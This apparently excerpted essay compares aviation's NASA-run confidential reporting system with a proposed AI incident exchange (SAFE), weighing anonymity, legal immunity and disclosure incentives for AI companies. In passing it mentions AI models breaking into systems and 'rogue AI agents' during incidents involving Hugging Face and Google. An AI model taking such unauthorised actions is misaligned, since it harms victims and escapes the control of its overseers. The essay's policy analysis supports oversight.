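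Companies could publish how many internal reports they receive, how long they take to investigate them, and how often they change something as a result. But a company with 40 reports a year might have more safety problems than one with two, or its staff might be less afraid to report them. An anonymous survey asking employees whether they had seen a problem and whether they had reported it would help distinguish between these explanations.

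### How pilots report mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. After an internal report, United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system the next year, but pilots had good reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations don't qualify.

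The system has received more than two million reports. No reporter's identity has ever leaked, according to *Flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish. The system's record shows that many people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient and expect little punishment.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System's database can't show how common any kind of mistake is, because people choose whether to report. It also can't show how much the system has improved safety, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have changed since 1976. The number of reports doesn't show why pilots send them. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude may want to warn others, avoid a suspension, or both. Reports from people who saw a hazard but broke no rule would be better evidence that people report out of duty, because those people have no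 penalty to avoid.

A pilot who used the aviation reporting system wrote in CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?* that people report voluntarily only when they believe it "will make things safer, including for themselves". Pilots are on board the aircraft, so their interests largely match the public's. An AI engineer who reports a flawed safeguard may be no safer as a result and may lose money. Engineers also don't need a government licence to work, and the punishment they fear comes mostly from their employer, so a regulator's promise of leniency would give them little protection.

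Anonymity would also be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Perhaps ten people at one of them know about a particular failed test. NASA's method would have to remove so much detail that a report might no longer be useful to other developers.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, a group of technology companies proposed a system for collecting confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's system as a model for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would also look for common causes and publish advice. The proposal comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 100 members, according to Cybersecurity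 Dive.

TinyFish lists these deadlines in the draft:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Notify the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data or systems were exposed |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings |
| 90 days | Report on progress in fixing the problem |

Under these deadlines, Google, for example, would have had to publish preliminary findings by late August 2026, before the *Wall Street Journal* asked about its breaches. Unlike SB 53, the draft also covers near misses, so other companies could learn from failures that hurt no one.

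SAFE offers the confidentiality of aviation reporting but not its immunity. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) pointed out that it has no formal legal protection for companies that volunteer damaging details. Regulators and victims would keep their legal rights, and TinyFish warns that someone suing a company could demand the records that company kept for SAFE. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But he said this a week after the proposal came out, and companies risk much less by welcoming a draft than by submitting a report that could end up in court.

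Immunity might make a large difference to a company that cares only about money. If it cut the cost of disclosure in the invented example from \$50 million to \$20 million, disclosure would be cheaper than secrecy once the chance of exposure passed 10%, instead of 25%. But if the company saved that \$30 million because its victims could no longer sue, the victims would bear the loss. A narrower rule could prevent the report itself from being used as evidence but still let victims prove their case in other ways.

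SAFE would collect reports from organisations, whereas NASA takes them directly from individual pilots. An engineer whose managers kept an incident quiet would still need another route, such as the attorney general. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) favoured combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, which would make it harder for one manager to block all three.

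The Linux Foundation said that Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to draft the proposal. Hugging Face was a victim of that summer's attacks, and none of the five had disclosed a break-in by its own models. SAFE would need reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which had the most to disclose and would risk the most by disclosing it without immunity.
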